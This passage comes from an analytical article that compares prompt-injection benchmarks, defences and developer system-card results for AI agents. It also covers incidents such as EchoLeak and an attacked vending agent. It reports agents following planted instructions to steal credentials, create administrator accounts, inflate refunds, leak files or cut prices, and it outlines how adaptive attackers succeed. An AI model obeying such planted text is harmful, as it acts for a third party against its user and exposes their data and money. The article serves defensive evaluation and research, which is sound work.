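Fable 5.1 has the best score on the fixed benchmark but the worst of these three against the trained attacker. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also change order. In the July figures that Schneier quoted, attackers beat Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time, nearly three times the rate for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 does far better than Opus 5 against the trained attacker. The scenarios differ, and an attacker trained on older Claude models may work better against some newer ones than others. Still, all of these tests use hidden instructions on models from one company,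 and a developer choosing between the models would reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

The probes are another example of a filter that protects less against a persistent attacker. They cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but they cut the number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once by only 42%. Anthropic points out that allowing 200 attempts at scenarios on which the attacker had trained is generous to the attacker, because real attackers risk being noticed if they keep trying.

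### Long tasks

In the tests described so far, the agent usually had little left to do after reading the attack. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, lets the agent keep working. It has 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a server, and the agent works in an isolated Linux system, running one command per turn. The researchers planted 56 attacks in file names, file contents, settings, archives and command output, with goals that included stealing credentials and creating administrator accounts. They tested 19 models and collected 26,220 attacked runs without defences.

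The average success rate of 19.6% is well above the Arena's rates per attempt, although nobody tuned the attacks to the agent's replies. These rates aren't comparable, however, because *INFUSE* includes older and smaller models and does not require the agent to hide what it has done.

There is only weak evidence that longer tasks are more dangerous because the agent reads more outside text. Models that took more steps on clean tasks were compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.50, but that comparison covers only about 15 models. For any one model, the length of a run had almost no correlation with whether the attack succeeded. If reading more text were the main danger, longer runs should have been riskier for the same model.

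Differences in how models carry out tasks may explain more. *INFUSE* reports that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate steps in the task and carried them out. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time, but it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed very little.

These results are compatible with Rashidi's. In his experiment, the agent often finished before reaching an attack placed later in the task. *INFUSE* planted attacks in material that the agent was likely to need, so the agent had less chance of avoiding them in a long task. The number of steps seems to matter less than whether the agent encounters the attack while doing its task.

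The researchers then tested defences on a subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they chose because undefended agents did badly on them. The results are averages over five models.

| Defence | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a chat-safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
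| Explicit instructions against injections | 14.3% |

The two classifiers screen for harmful conversations, and a line in a settings file may not resemble one. Plain instructions worked much better than the classifiers, but they also changed the share of tasks completed, raising it by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowering it by 17 for Gemma 3 12B.

Some of the fall from 58.2% may reflect the choice of tasks on which undefended agents had done worst. For four of the five models, the prompt-only defences also ran on seven tasks instead of ten. More importantly, nobody adapted the attacks to the new instructions. A similar defence, which repeats the user's request, did little to stop Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

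The software around the model, often called the harness, also affects the result. *INFUSE* took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had led to a compromise and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The harness doesn't explain the whole drop, because successful attacks often fail on a second try even in the same setting. But the share that succeeded again ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the models that were easier to attack at first were not always easier to attack in the commercial agents. A model's score in one harness is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing it for another.

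### When the attack is part of the user's task

The last stage, where the software allows or blocks an action, is easiest to defend when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task. Summarising a report, for example, does not require creating an administrator account. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, published in November 2026, the attacker instead changes a value in a step the task requires, as when a buyer inflates a refund. The 90 cases cover office work, software projects and an online marketplace.

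With no defence, the success rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences, and the table gives averages over five models.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Progent: a policy on tool calls | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% |
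| ARGUS: a check that evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT: removal of injections plus a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT: removal of injections only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL: control over where values come from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

They also traced where each attack stopped, for agents running GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool-call controls in Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked only 11 of the 173 harmful calls that agents issued under those defences. Every blocked call failed a check on its arguments rather than on which tool the agent was using.

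CaMeL blocks nearly every attack at this stage, but it also stops most of the legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues' policies for it require important values to come from trusted fields, but in these tasks the agent often has to find them in outside text. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 54% of ordinary tasks, so how much legitimate work it stops depends heavily on how much the user leaves for the agent to look up.

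Most of the protection came from removing suspicious text before the agent read it. DRIFT's filter fully removed 53% to 60% of the attacks it examined, and it cut harmless text in fewer than 5% of runs. It removed about 80% of the attacks that gave the agent a goal, but only about 30% of those that misstated a fact or how to interpret one.

The *LLMail-Inject* organisers proposed a trade-off between evading a detector and influencing the model. In these results, it seems to hold for GLM-5 with some attacks. Among attacks that didn't misstate facts or their meaning, GLM-5 followed 14% when there was no filter, but only 3 of the 79 that got past the filter (4%). It followed attacks that did misstate them slightly more often when they got past the filter (14%) than when there was no filter (11%). Sonnet 4.5 showed little sign of a trade-off with either kind. Developers therefore can't assume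 that the attacks a detector misses will be weak.

An agent that objects to attacks more often is not necessarily much safer. Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted the planted text in 44% of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, and GLM-5 did so in 25%. Yet attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, 10% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for GLM-5, because GLM-5 more often carried on without reacting to the text. A test that measures refusals, as some password games in effect do, would have shown a large difference between two agents with nearly equal attack success rates.

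### An attacker who keeps talking

*INFUSE* lets an agent take many steps, and Gray Swan's benchmark gives the attacker several tries, but neither tests an attacker who exchanges several messages with the same running agent. An email agent that negotiates with suppliers would have such exchanges every day. A dishonest supplier could send a harmless-looking message, read the agent's reply and adapt the next message to it. A filter that checks each message separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

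The main benchmarks leave this out by design. The Arena tests a single turn, and b3 scores a single step of an agent's work. In *LLMail-Inject*, each email went into a fresh copy of the mailbox, so the assistant could not read anything from an earlier attempt. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark plant their text before the agent starts. One of b3's applications starts with an attack already in the agent's memory, but it does not measure how often an attacker could get one stored there.

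Single-turn success rates can't be extrapolated to longer conversations, because it isn't clear whether the estimates would be too high or too low. A conversation lets the attacker learn from the agent's replies, which raises the chance of success, but it also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of flagging each message, it would flag at least one message in a five-message exchange 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The real chance would depend on whether the messages looked suspicious for the same reasons, which none of these benchmarks measures.

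A live password game may be closer to this danger than the agent benchmarks are, because the player and the model respond to each other. However, the supplier, unlike a player, would not be the agent's user.

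## What is known about agents in actual use

An agent product includes a model, filters on what the agent reads, checks on what it does, and sometimes a second model that takes over certain requests. Developers attack some of these products themselves, or hire others to, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The developer chooses the tests and the attacks are staged, so a system card is not a record of real incidents. But it can show how a defence performs as part of a product, which most benchmarks don't measure.

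The table gives results published in September 2026. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Wrote the attacks against an older model | 2.64%, or 0% with safeguards |
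| Claude Fable 5.1 | Computer screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% with or without safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios | 56.87%, or 12.80% with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Scored one by one | Automated attacker, also used in training | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Fixed list of contest attacks | 8.5% with safeguards |
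| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Fixed list of contest attacks | 9.2% |

The last two rates are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the others are the share of individual attempts that succeed. Gray Swan tested Gemini through its public service, which may have had extra safeguards. Rates for Fable 5.1 alone range from 0% to 57%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the attacker and in the software around the model.

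### A stronger attacker, and a substitute model

In coding tasks, Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, a higher rate than against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. However, a safety filter redirects requests that look like hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic reports gave 95% of the valid responses in this test. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate fairly describes what a customer would get, but it is little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks.

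Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
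| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose 34-fold although the scenarios stayed the same. Anthropic reasonably calls the new setup a stress test, since it heavily favours the attacker. A reader who had seen only the 2.68% figure could not have known how much a weak attacker had lowered it. Anthropic's probes stopped most of the attempts that had succeeded against Opus 5, but every scenario could still be broken.

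All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is close to immune, because the filter determined which requests reached it. If the filter diverts the requests with the most dangerous-looking attacks, the rest are probably easier to resist.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, the cheaper Haiku 5.5, released in October, roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating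 a computer through its screen.

### One browser agent since 2025

Anthropic has published prompt-injection success rates for its browser agent since the first research preview, so the agent is one of the few products whose rates can be followed over time. The 2025 rows describe versions that have long been replaced.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
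| August 2025 | Research preview | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive automated attacker | – | About 1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Same | 2.64% | 0% |

The fall in the last column is large, but the test kept changing, so not all the figures are directly comparable. In November 2025 the attacker combined many techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective. By July 2026 the attacks came from professional red teamers. The rate without safeguards was higher for Opus 4.8 than for the research preview a year earlier, almost certainly because the attacks were harder rather than because the model was worse. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more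 reliable, since both faced the same July test.

The July results also separate the model from the product. Without safeguards, the rates for four Claude models ranged from 0.93% to 31.5%. With "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls to the probes on incoming text, Anthropic recorded one success in 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 and none on the other three. The safeguards therefore did nearly all the work for the weaker models. A benchmark of models alone would have found large differences between them that a user of the finished product would hardly have noticed, at least against these attacks. (The version without safeguards exists only for testing, because the product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes.)

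The Decoder, a technology news site, called the zero for Opus 5 a big deal, given that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The September result is still compatible with about one in 37 such scenarios (2.7%) being breakable, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 110 independent scenarios would be 0.973<sup>110</sup>, or about 5%. The September attacks were also developed on Opus 4.7, and someone who could practise against the current model with auto mode switched on might do better. These tables also don't show how many harmless actions auto mode blocks.

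Anthropic wrote of the 2025 figure that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. The agent always encounters the attack in these tests, so the rates don't account for the chance that an agent in actual use never opens the page containing it.

### Direct and indirect rates for one system

OpenAI publishes results for both direct and indirect attacks on the same model, which is the most useful comparison for a developer with game data. In the direct test, a user tries to override instructions from the developer or the system. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, supplies the attacks for both tests.

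GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so it failed on 0.01% and 0.21%. Indirect attacks were about 75 times as likely as direct ones to succeed against Sol, and about 20 times as likely against Astra. Astra had the lower failure rate on both kinds of attack, so the direct test ranked the two models correctly, but the direct rate would have been far too low as an estimate of the indirect rate for either model.

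Two models provide very little evidence, and the direct test isn't a password game, though the two have much in common. The attacks may also have had different goals. Because OpenAI used its own attacker, GPT-Red, to help train the models, the low rates partly measure how well they have learned to resist that attacker.

Gray Swan's benchmark gives some idea of how much that matters. Anthropic's July comparison included all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

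| Model | OpenAI's indirect test | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns rank the models in exactly opposite order. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and may be noise, but a reader could not predict from them that Luna would be more than twice as easy to break as Sol in the other column. Both columns measure indirect injection, so testing the right kind of attack was not enough to determine which model was safest.

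OpenAI's own report shows an even larger gap. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, compared with 3.77% in the indirect injection test. Astra also read the board and followed none of them. The test fits the definition of an indirect injection reasonably well, because the instructions were in outside text that the user had not written or approved, although OpenAI classifies it under alignment instead. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate should not be read as an estimate of ordinary risk.

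### Why the published rates don't line up

Attack success rates for a single model can differ widely between tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's public contest. In another Gray Swan test, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In Anthropic's browser extension, it was about 1%. These rates are compatible because the contest rate averages over everything contestants tried, the second test starts from attacks already known to be strong, and the browser extension rate includes the product's safeguards.

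The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Claude appeared safer in coding than in computer use in February 2026, but less safe by September. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical environment. By the 200th attempt, the graphical rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, trained attackers' success rates against Fable 5.1 were 0.07% for computer use and 56.87% for coding. The newer coding attacker and the substitute model probably explain most of that reversal. Fable 5.1 still failed most often in computer use on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark.

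Developers also retire tests when their models do too well on them. Anthropic stopped reporting results from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models were close to the maximum, and OpenAI dropped two older injection tests for the same reason. This keeps the results informative but makes them harder to compare over time. A benchmark can also get harder without changing its name. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 20.0% in July and 27.0% on the September version. Astra's 8.5% should therefore be compared with the 27.0%, though even that comparison is imperfect because Astra had safeguards switched on.

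Some published figures have had to be corrected. Anthropic disclosed in September that extended reasoning had been on for the newest Claude models in Gray Swan's runs labelled "without thinking". For Opus 5 operating a computer, the attack success rate without reasoning rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction. The September test also allowed requests to pass to older models, so the setting error may not explain the whole increase.

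A password game's success rate is an even less direct measure of how secure agents are in actual use. It averages over players of all skill levels, and any correct password counts as a success, however the player got it. Anthropic's 2026 attack success rates for products come from tests with between 14 and 129 scenarios and selected or trained attackers. If a game attack succeeds 5% of the time and a product attack 0.1% of the time, the model in the product may be more robust, the attacks may be worse suited to it, or a filter may have blocked them before the model read anything.

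### Attacks on products in use

The best-known repaired flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. The instruction arrived in an ordinary email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. If Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could leak information from the employee's other messages and files to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

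EchoLeak confirms that an assistant in a widely used product can retrieve a stranger's text, follow the instructions in it and send data out, as in the agent benchmarks. A password game covers only the middle step, following the instructions. But EchoLeak is a single flaw, so it doesn't provide a success rate, and Microsoft has repaired it, so it doesn't measure Copilot's security today.

OpenAI has also attacked Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of the company's offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, list an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A vending agent presumably needs to be able to change prices and orders, so removing those tools would not have been a good fix. A discount limit enforced by ordinary software would have blocked the 50-cent sale regardless of the model's output.

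People outside laboratories do plant instructions for AI models. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei searched research preprints and found 17, by authors at 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. These were crude, mostly one to three sentences asking for a favourable review. A search for suspicious text will tend to find clumsy injections like these. It would miss a false refund figure in a plausible email, which doesn't look like an injection. The count also doesn't show how many reviewers gave the papers to a model, or how many models followed the instructions.

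Estimating the number of incidents from a developer's attack success rate requires a count of the injections its agents read. At a rate of 0.1%, about one attack a month would succeed if the agents read 1,000 injections in that time, and about 1,000 would succeed if they read a million. The injection results for Fable 5.1 and Astra don't include this count, and TechRepublic rightly warns against reading OpenAI's percentages as the probability of a breach.
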